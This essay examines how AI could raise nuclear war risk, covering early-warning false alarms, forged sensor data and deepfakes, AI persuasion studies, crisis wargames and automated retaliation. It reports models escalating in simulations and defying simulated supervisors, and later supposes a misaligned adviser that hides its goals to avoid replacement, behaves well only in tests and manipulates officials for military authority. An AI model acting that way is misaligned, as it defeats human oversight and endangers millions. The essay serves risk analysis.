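On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket that American and Norwegian scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from that site. A Russian early-warning general quoted by the Nuclear Museum said that a civilian rocket and a nuclear missile look practically the same early in flight. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

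Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase. Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed it and some evidence suggests that officials merely showed Yeltsin how the briefcase worked the day after the incident.

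### Whether the safeguards worked

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because duplicate sensors and sensible people had caught the error before it could spread. The Soviet record partly supports his view. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an alert order to about thirty missile command centres, and Podvig reports that only one obeyed.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a serious confrontation or a Soviet missile test, and that officials who blame a cheap chip avoid asking what is wrong with the design. Journalists at the time also suggested that Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off and raise their own alert, which American officers would then see. A Pentagon official could only say he hoped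 the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Five serious alarms without a launch can't settle the dispute. If each had carried a 45 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of surviving all five would have been

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or one in twenty. The record therefore counts strongly only against very high risks per alarm. American command centres also held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about missile launches, all of which ended safely, but they judged fewer than 100 of these launches a year to be a potential threat to North America.

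The record of false alarms is an even poorer guide to deliberate deception, because a planned fake would be more convincing than an accident. The faulty chip showed different numbers of missiles at different command centres, and the Soviet software reported an attack too small to make military sense. Someone faking an attack would choose a believable number of missiles and wait for a crisis. Soviet operators also distrusted their alarms because the equipment failed so often, and better equipment will remove some of that useful suspicion. As early as 1980, Senate investigators worried that an enemy could feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its operators. But a deceiver would still have to get past the comparison with a separate source, which was the main safeguard in 1979.

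### How much a second sensor adds

A worked example shows why that comparison is so valuable and how a forger could defeat it. All the figures are invented. Suppose that, at a given moment, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects a real attack 99.9 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an attack is real after one alarm is

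(0.00001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.09.

Even with an excellent sensor, the alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be false, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. If a second, independent sensor also sounds, the calculation starts from a 9 per cent probability of a real attack instead of 1 in 100,000, and the probability rises to about 99.9 per cent.

Now suppose that one deceiver controls both sensors and causes any false alarm. Whenever the first sensor gives a false alarm, so does the second. The second alarm is then about equally likely whether the attack is real or forged, so it adds almost no evidence, and the chance of a real attack stays at about 9 per cent. An officer who still assumed that the sensors were independent would be 99.9 per cent sure that the attack was real.

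Officers would not know whether someone was forging the signals. If the chance that someone was forging both at that moment were 1 in a million, the probability that two alarms meant a real attack would be about 91 per cent. If forgery were as likely as attack, at 1 in 100,000, that probability would be about 50 per cent. Even a small chance that both signals were forged removes much of the certainty that the second sensor was supposed to provide.

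The starting probability matters just as much. During a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000. A single alarm would then raise it to 91 per cent. A deceiver who can't reach the second sensor could therefore try to create a crisis first.

### Forged data and forged people

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), a blog post by Oliver Guest, describes how a state or terrorist group could hack one country's early-warning system to start a war between two others. Forging sensor data is the most direct form of deception and the hardest, because the attacker has to enter some of the same guarded networks that make an unauthorised launch difficult. The faults of 1979 and 1980 suggest that an attacker might target the computers that receive the sensor data. Both arose in NORAD's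 computers, where one fault could show hundreds of nonexistent missiles while the satellites and radars worked normally. The false warnings did not convince people for long because other command centres had their own data from some of the sensors, so an intruder would have to corrupt those feeds as well.

Rethink Priorities also raises the opposite problem, that a leader who fears hackers have blinded the warning system may not be reassured by a screen that shows no missiles. Revealing a break-in could therefore do harm even if the attacker never faked a missile warning.

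Guest's rough guess is that present-day kinds of AI make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely, and that a fifth of this increase comes from worse information. Worse information alone would therefore raise the risk by about 6 per cent in relative terms, for example from 10 per cent to 10.6 per cent. He did no formal modelling, and the guess leaves out the far more powerful AI that most takeover scenarios involve.

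Fabricated messages, voices and video require much less access. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin ended the call when the caller began asking strange questions, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia. In 2025 an impostor contacted three foreign ministers, using AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. American officials said the attempt had failed.

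In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a cruder fake, an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, by writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. No AI was involved, and no forces moved. These cases show that forgeries can reach senior people, and in Cardin's case hold their attention for a while, but none of them led to a military decision. A video can't put missiles on a radar screen, but it could more realistically be used to make a later alarm believable.

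### Changing what leaders believe

An AI could also spend months persuading leaders that a rival is preparing to attack. Recent experiments show that AI is very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired members of the public with AI systems or human persuaders to discuss British policy questions. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

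Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could produce. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its lead over people was also smaller with participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. Leaders with expert advisers might therefore be harder to sway, though the experiment included no such leaders.

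Persuading people secretly is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a barely detectable amount. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities, since the subject never came up for 40 per cent of the secret persuasion group.

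This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly reshape anyone's beliefs. It applies less well to an AI that helps write a president's intelligence briefings, because the briefings would discuss the rival's intentions every morning. But a president also hears from ministers, generals and allied governments, and the AI would have to keep its claims consistent with theirs.

Changing a leader's opinion also falls far short of getting them to order a launch. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but found no sign that the AI's effect on attitudes predicted its effect on behaviour. Signing a petition takes little effort and carries almost no risk, whereas a leader who orders a nuclear strike expects to lose cities in return,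 and no experiment comes close to testing that decision.

### Why the deception might fail

Leaders and their staff rarely act on one source. Brzezinski waited for confirmation although he believed the first report, and Petrov looked for reasons to doubt his computer. Lies also tend to leave evidence that advisers can check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that techniques that make AI more persuasive also make it less accurate. AI can correct false beliefs as well as plant them. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

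Defenders can use AI on the sensor data too. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests comparing the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that indicate a fault. Software like this might have exposed the errors of 1980 and 1983 within seconds. Messmer agrees that faster analysis could give leaders more time, but warns that AI could cause new false alarms, partly because there have been so few nuclear crises to train it on.

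Using AI to check a warning has the same weakness as using a second sensor. If the AI reads data that the deceiver has already altered, its agreement adds almost no evidence. If the deceiver controls the AI itself, leaders may trust the forgery more than they would have trusted the raw data. The check is most useful when it relies on a source the deceiver is unlikely to have reached, such as a radar feed that bypasses the central computers or an officer who can telephone the radar station.

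## AI as adviser or decision-maker in a nuclear crisis

Officials who let an AI check missile warnings give it a small role in nuclear command, which they could later expand. A leader with ten minutes to decide might ask the same system what the enemy will do next, or which response would end the war soonest. A government that expects to lose its capital in the first strike might let a machine retaliate on its behalf. In these cases people would give the AI its power, so nobody would have to break into any system.

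### Four degrees of delegation

A machine can have four roles in a decision to use nuclear weapons, and each leaves people less to decide:

| Role of the machine | What people still decide | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts sensor data and intelligence reports | What the data mean and how to respond | AI-assisted intelligence analysis in the 2026 Iran war |
| Recommends and ranks responses | Which response to choose, if any | AI-assisted planning in the same war |
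| Launches automatically under preset conditions | The conditions, and when to switch the system on | The Soviet Perimeter system, in part |
| Decides whether, when and where to strike | Nothing, once they have handed over authority | None known |

An AI that recommends options has more power than it may seem to, because it also chooses which options to leave out. If it shows a general three of ten possible responses, the general may never learn what the other seven were.

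According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected one and the system had lost contact with the country's leaders, it treated them as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

On this account, Perimeter fell just short of an automatic launch, because an officer still had to decide whether to attack after the system had determined who could give the order. Maas and colleagues describe a more automatic system. How much the two descriptions differ depends on how free the officer was to refuse, when he would have had evidence of a nuclear attack and nobody to consult.

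Perimeter followed fixed rules and needed no AI. Those rules required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with Moscow, so a radar error could not have satisfied them. But a single explosion that cut off Moscow might have, whoever caused it.

The Pentagon has so far made little use of AI for nuclear purposes. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited an assessment they had made two years earlier and found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat". Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting command networks from hackers, but the department is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence, operations and office work. This may reflect current priorities more than settled policy. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, quoted in Futurism, knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to bring AI into nuclear command.

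### Payne's crisis games

The best-known evidence about how AI might handle a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline.

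On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models moved simultaneously. They chose actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional fighting and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options for his analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

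Press coverage gave the impression that the models used nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The figure counts games, not decisions. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. (Confusingly, the two sides also exchanged nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95 per cent of games.) All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models differed considerably in how far they went:

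| Highest steps reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the type of game. In open-ended games it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of the time. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold.

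No model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Nuclear threats also worked poorly. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only a quarter of the time.

One feature of the design inflated the violence. Payne included random accidents to represent miscommunication and technical failure, and an online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these could only make matters worse. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. At 10 per cent, a game with 20 such actions would have an

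1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

chance of at least one accident. In the tournament, 46 accidents occurred, and 86 per cent of games had one or more.

Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the software raised both to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose the third. According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Payne reports the accidents openly, and they do not account for the models' readiness to use tactical weapons, but the headlines greatly exaggerated how much the models sought annihilation.

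### What simulated crises can predict

Earlier experiments also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models, including GPT-4, acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove the problem, and some models launched nuclear strikes against the orders of their simulated supervisors.

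These studies agree on the direction, but they test a different role from an adviser's. Payne's models played heads of state, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner, and aggression tended to succeed, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. No real lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction. An AI advising a real president would have different instructions, and a human could reject its advice.

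Payne also had no people play the same games, so his results can't show that AI is more warlike than human leaders. Another 2024 experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Both groups were taking part in an exercise rather than a real crisis. Newer models have since replaced those used in all of these experiments, and they might do better or worse.

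The sensitivity to framing is more useful than the headline percentages. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it extremely cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused part of the change. Even so, a test without time pressure is a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real nuclear crisis, where time pressure would be heavy.

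### Singer's case that no government will delegate a launch

The defence analyst P. W. Singer thinks researchers who run such experiments are asking the wrong question. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he makes a four-part case that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, now or in the future.

His technical argument is that AI isn't reliable enough, because an enemy could manipulate its inputs and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. These are good reasons not to trust such a system, but governments have deployed dangerous systems before. Perimeter needed no training data because its designers wrote the rules themselves. A state that wanted only to guarantee retaliation might accept a system almost as crude.

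Singer also cites an American law and a Chinese-American understanding that keep people in control, though he concedes that governments could change or ignore them. He puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders who would never let an AI choose a Supreme Court judge are unlikely to let it decide on nuclear war, and that voters would punish them for suggesting it. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Dictators want to share power even less. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

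This argument is convincing when the leader is alive and able to decide, but weaker when the leader is dead or out of reach, which is the situation Perimeter was built for. A dictator who fears being killed in a first strike gives up nothing during his lifetime by arranging for a machine to retaliate after his death. The arrangement may even protect him by deterring the attack.

The last part of the argument is that nuclear planners have less use for AI that can search and react quickly, because they mostly choose large, fixed targets in advance. In the first four weeks of the Iran war, by contrast, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, many of them hidden or moving, and AI helped to find them. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

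The procurement evidence is limited because China's most secret projects are unlikely to appear in published requests. The point about fixed targets does not apply to mobile launchers and submarines, which AI might help to find. That would give a nuclear state a reason to want AI involved in its targeting, although it would still not need AI to make the decision.

These arguments make full delegation look unlikely and conditional retaliation somewhat less unlikely. They apply much less to AI advisers. Singer argues that leaders won't blindly follow a machine's advice when it contradicts their own judgement, but advice can also shape that judgement. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) deals with this more ordinary possibility, in which existing AI systems influence whether and when states go to war. Singer himself worries about people misjudging the AI they use.

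### Threats that a leader cannot withdraw

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A nuclear-armed opponent may not believe a threat, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could have the same effect, because it would not factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless somebody programmed it to.

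Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automating nuclear launch affects threats, using survey experiments on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO countries come to Estonia's aid. Some participants were told that people controlled the Russian weapons, and others that the launch was automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. In their research paper, they are more cautious and call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" across the three samples.

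A hypothetical example shows why a leader might be tempted to automate and why doing so might still be a mistake. Suppose each side values Estonia at 1 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. If NATO thinks resisting carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war, its expected loss is 0.5, less than Estonia is worth, so it resists. If automation raises that chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and NATO should back down.

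Russia faces the same danger if NATO does not. Let *r* be the probability that NATO resists the automated threat. Russia gains 1 if NATO gives way, and otherwise has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, so its expected gain is

(1 − *r*) − *r* × 0.05 × 100 = 1 − 6*r*.

This is positive only if *r* is below one in six. Russia would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that NATO would believe the threat and act on it.

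It is hard to convince an adversary that nuclear weapons have been automated. Russia could announce that it had automated its weapons but secretly keep an off switch, and NATO would know that this was possible. Proving that no switch existed would mean revealing how the system worked, which would help anyone who wanted to disable it. Survey participants accept such details because the researchers state them as facts, whereas a real government would have to rely on spies and guesswork. The worst combination for both sides is a machine that really will fire and an adversary that doubts it.

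Singer's point about leaders who love power also counts against automated threats, because a leader who automates a threat gives up control. The two arguments are compatible, because most leaders might refuse to automate while one who was losing a war might still try it. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automating threats, and their experiments measure how the target of a threat would react, not how willing any government is to make one.

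Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have also defended automated retaliation, arguing in earlier essays that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington. A system that makes retaliation certain could in principle calm a crisis, since leaders who trust it have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But it could also fail too fast for people to stop it, and the destruction of a city could not be undone. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before the market recovered.

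### Trusting the machine

People who work with automated systems tend to question the output too little, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It can develop even when everyone behaves sensibly. If an analyst reads 20 AI-written reports a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, such a mistake will come up about once every 50 working days, and checking each report thoroughly will come to seem like a waste of time.

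Such an error recently led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that during the Iran war, an intelligence report wrongly identified the ship, which was in the Middle East, as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report.

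*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US called off an operation to board a Chinese ship after officials worked out that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of the article's four anonymous sources said the false intelligence report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would still have been several steps away from nuclear war, and human checks did catch the error, but only after the false report had spread through the military and set forces in motion.

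*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts this episode with the popular picture of a human in control, usually someone like Petrov. An officer whose AI has been right for years, and the officer's superiors, would have less reason to doubt it than Petrov had to doubt his new satellites.

### Short deadlines and narrow menus

AI may shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. Singer's main example is the boost-glide weapon, which is launched by a rocket and then steers itself through the atmosphere at very high speed. It can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders may detect it late. He estimates that this could leave leaders less than ten minutes for a decision that once took 15 to 30. Under such pressure, leaders tend to fix on the first plausible idea. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options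 in the first days and dropped them after longer discussion.

Leaders would be most drawn to an AI adviser when they had the least time to question it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders will receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. The settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis combined a naval blockade with a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret concession over missiles in Turkey. A program that ranked military responses by speed or probability of success might have ranked that combination low or never produced it.

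A list of options can distort a decision even when the list is accurate. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) draws on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults, which are described in full in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear weapon on a major city to end it sooner and save American troops.

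The nuclear strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of respondents who were told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and by 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million. A death toll twenty times as high reduced support by only four percentage points. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims.

When participants then saw both nuclear options side by side, support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two weapons rose to 40 per cent. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. Whoever writes the list of options, human or machine, can therefore change the decision without giving false information, by adding an option that hardly anyone will choose.

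The participants were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question with no deadline and no AI involved, and Iran could not have hit back with nuclear weapons. The experiments are good evidence about how people compare options, but it is only a reasonable guess that presidents with AI-written briefings are open to the same effect. Slovic and Lin also describe a hypothetical exercise in which an AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving and a worried official sees a possible preparation for attack. Better software would not correct that mistake, because the official misinterprets an accurate report.

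### An adviser that changes in a crisis

Every problem described so far could arise with an AI that has no goals of its own. A misaligned adviser could also give sensible advice for years and then bad advice when it matters most. This could happen in two ways.

The simpler explanation is that a real crisis differs from anything in the AI's training. Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. The AI would not be hiding anything, but its good behaviour would have depended on conditions that no longer held, much as GPT-5.2's restraint seems to have depended on having no deadline.

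A misaligned AI might also deliberately hide its goals, understanding that engineers would replace it if it revealed them, and behave well until it judged that its advice would have real consequences. A capable AI might be able to tell a test from a real nuclear crisis, because real crises are rare and hard to imitate. A convincing fake would need false traffic from satellites, embassies and armed forces all over the world.

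Testing gives only limited assurance about how an AI adviser would behave in a real nuclear crisis. Suppose an adviser goes through 300 simulated crises without once giving reckless advice. By a standard statistical rule, its evaluators could be 95 per cent confident that it would do so in less than 1 per cent of similar crises. But if the AI can tell that a crisis is real, or if the real crisis is too different from the simulations, the evaluators can infer very little from those results about what it will do.

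Researchers have shown parts of this scenario in simulations, where models have behaved differently under deadlines, deceived their opponents and disobeyed simulated supervisors. Nobody has shown that an AI would keep a hidden goal through years of military testing and then act on it in a nuclear crisis, and no government is known to have given an AI a role in which it could try.

Such an adviser would also need a reason to cause a nuclear war. As long as it depends on power stations and chip factories that the war would destroy, it might gain more by using fear of an enemy to win military authority than by starting a war. Agent-5 does this in *AI 2027* when it argues that China is building powerful new weapons. Officials would struggle to detect this manipulation, because a loyal adviser facing a real threat might recommend the same thing.

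## How other crises and rivalry over AI could end in nuclear war

Leaders can come to fear an enemy without a misaligned AI adviser encouraging them. A conflict between states may start with a disease outbreak, a failed harvest, a border war or a rival's data centres, and nuclear-armed governments can turn it into a catastrophe even if AI plays no part in operating the weapons.

### Wars that begin without AI

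Some nuclear states reserve the right to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. India's 2003 doctrine does so for major biological or chemical attacks, and Russia's covers any weapon of mass destruction used against Russia or its allies. But a government would first have to identify the attacker, which can take years. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, early suspicion fell partly on al-Qaeda and Iraq. The FBI took almost seven years to name an American army scientist, who had died before prosecutors could charge him. The letters killed five people, and a government would be under much more pressure to strike before investigators had finished if an epidemic had killed millions. No nuclear state has suffered a biological attack on that scale, so the evidence for this scenario consists of written policy and the slowness of past investigations.

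The evidence that climate or food stress could cause a nuclear war is weaker. Research on drought, heat and violence mostly concerns civil wars and local fighting. The closest case between nuclear states is the dispute over the Indus. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended a treaty on sharing the rivers that most of Pakistan's farming depends on. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Terrorism rather than drought started that dispute, but dependence on the rivers made it more dangerous.

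A conventional war that hits nuclear forces is the best documented of these dangers. In May 2025 India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters of the organisation that runs Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Reports followed that India had also hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear site. The evidence therefore supports a strike near nuclear command, but not on warheads. Three weeks later Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate, but Russia replied with conventional weapons, as Pakistan had. Neither country had lost more than a small part of its nuclear forces,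 so their restraint is weak evidence of how a government would act if it thought it was about to lose them all.

Some groups have wanted mass death for its own sake. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalypse, tried and failed to make effective biological weapons before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. No such group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, and a single bomb would destroy only one city. The harm could become existential only if a government blamed another state and attacked it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon expects AI to make this kind of terrorism easier. He argues that the spread of biological, chemical and perhaps nuclear weapons to individuals and small groups is a bigger danger than a war of conquest between great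 powers. He writes that if AI let anyone make a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

### Why rivalry over AI could lead to war

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would go far beyond them. Some officials and writers expect the first country to build such a system to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A rival government that believes this has a reason to act before the system is built.

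Fearon's work on states identified two causes of war that Goldstein applied to people and AI. Nobody can enforce the promises each side makes, and each side has private information about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. Leaders' mistakes can also lead to war. A fast AI race could make all three problems worse.

Governments keep many of their promises because others could punish them for breaking them, but a country with a decisive advantage would no longer face that punishment. The United States might sincerely promise not to use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to overthrow the Chinese government, but China would have no way to hold a later president to it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that American developers could write the promise into the AI itself, forbidding it to help overthrow foreign governments or to let anyone build a successor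 without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the AI contained the rule.

An example with invented figures shows how this could lead to an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders think that if they let an American project finish, they have a 40 per cent chance of losing their independence. Sabotage carries a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war but, if no war follows, cuts the later danger to 10 per cent. Their total risk would be

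0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 ≈ 0.24,

so sabotage looks safer than waiting. If the Americans could rebuild quickly, so that the later danger fell only to 35 per cent, the total would be about 45 per cent and waiting would be better. A promise that China believed could also remove the motive, if it lowered the risk of waiting to 20 per cent. The decision depends as much on whether sabotage would work as on how frightened the leaders are.

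Private information is a problem because a country can't easily use a secret lead in bargaining. If it demonstrates a new weapon or a better way of finding submarines, its rivals get a chance to copy or counter it. If it keeps the advance secret, they may push a dispute too far because they don't know how weak they have become. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that some breakthroughs would be nearly invisible from outside, such as software that finds missile launchers in satellite images a country already collects. A rival could miss such a breakthrough or imagine one that hadn't happened.

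Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about when mistakes are most likely. Kreps thinks the danger lies mainly in a long approach to AGI, when nobody knows how capable anyone else's systems are, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but racing countries have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. In the same volume, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true.

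A leader might also reject a reasonable compromise out of national pride. Sharing control of AI with a rival could look like surrender, even if the deal would protect everyone in the country.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, and many policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a rival's AI would look much more dangerous if it were visibly speeding up its own development. War might also start over another dispute, such as China's claim to Taiwan, whose chip factories would be a bigger prize in an AI race.

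### Whether AI could remove a second strike

How much a nuclear state should fear a rival's AI depends largely on whether the state could still retaliate. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but Fearon argues that its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. AI would change this only if it let a country destroy, block or disable almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons.

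Submarines are the hardest to find. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic detectors that sense steel hulls, and satellites that pick up small surface wakes. But underwater drones don't last long, many sensors would have to sit in hostile waters, and a defender can play recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. That is a long time to forecast anything involving AI, but much of the difficulty comes from the physics of seawater, which better software can't change.

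Lorries that carry missiles are more exposed, and Russia and China rely on them heavily. Governments hold huge collections of satellite images that analysts have no time to examine but an AI could search. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an AI plenty of examples to learn from. The AI would only need to narrow each launcher's location to an area small enough for the attacker to bombard with nuclear warheads. The defender could hang nets over roads, deploy fake launchers, move launchers under cloud and, in a war, destroy the satellites. Several of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI.

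An attacker would have to find nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Raising the chance of hitting each target to 99.9 per cent would still leave about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker's estimate would also be doubtful, because nobody can rehearse such a strike, and one kind of decoy that fooled the software could make the estimates for many targets wrong at once.

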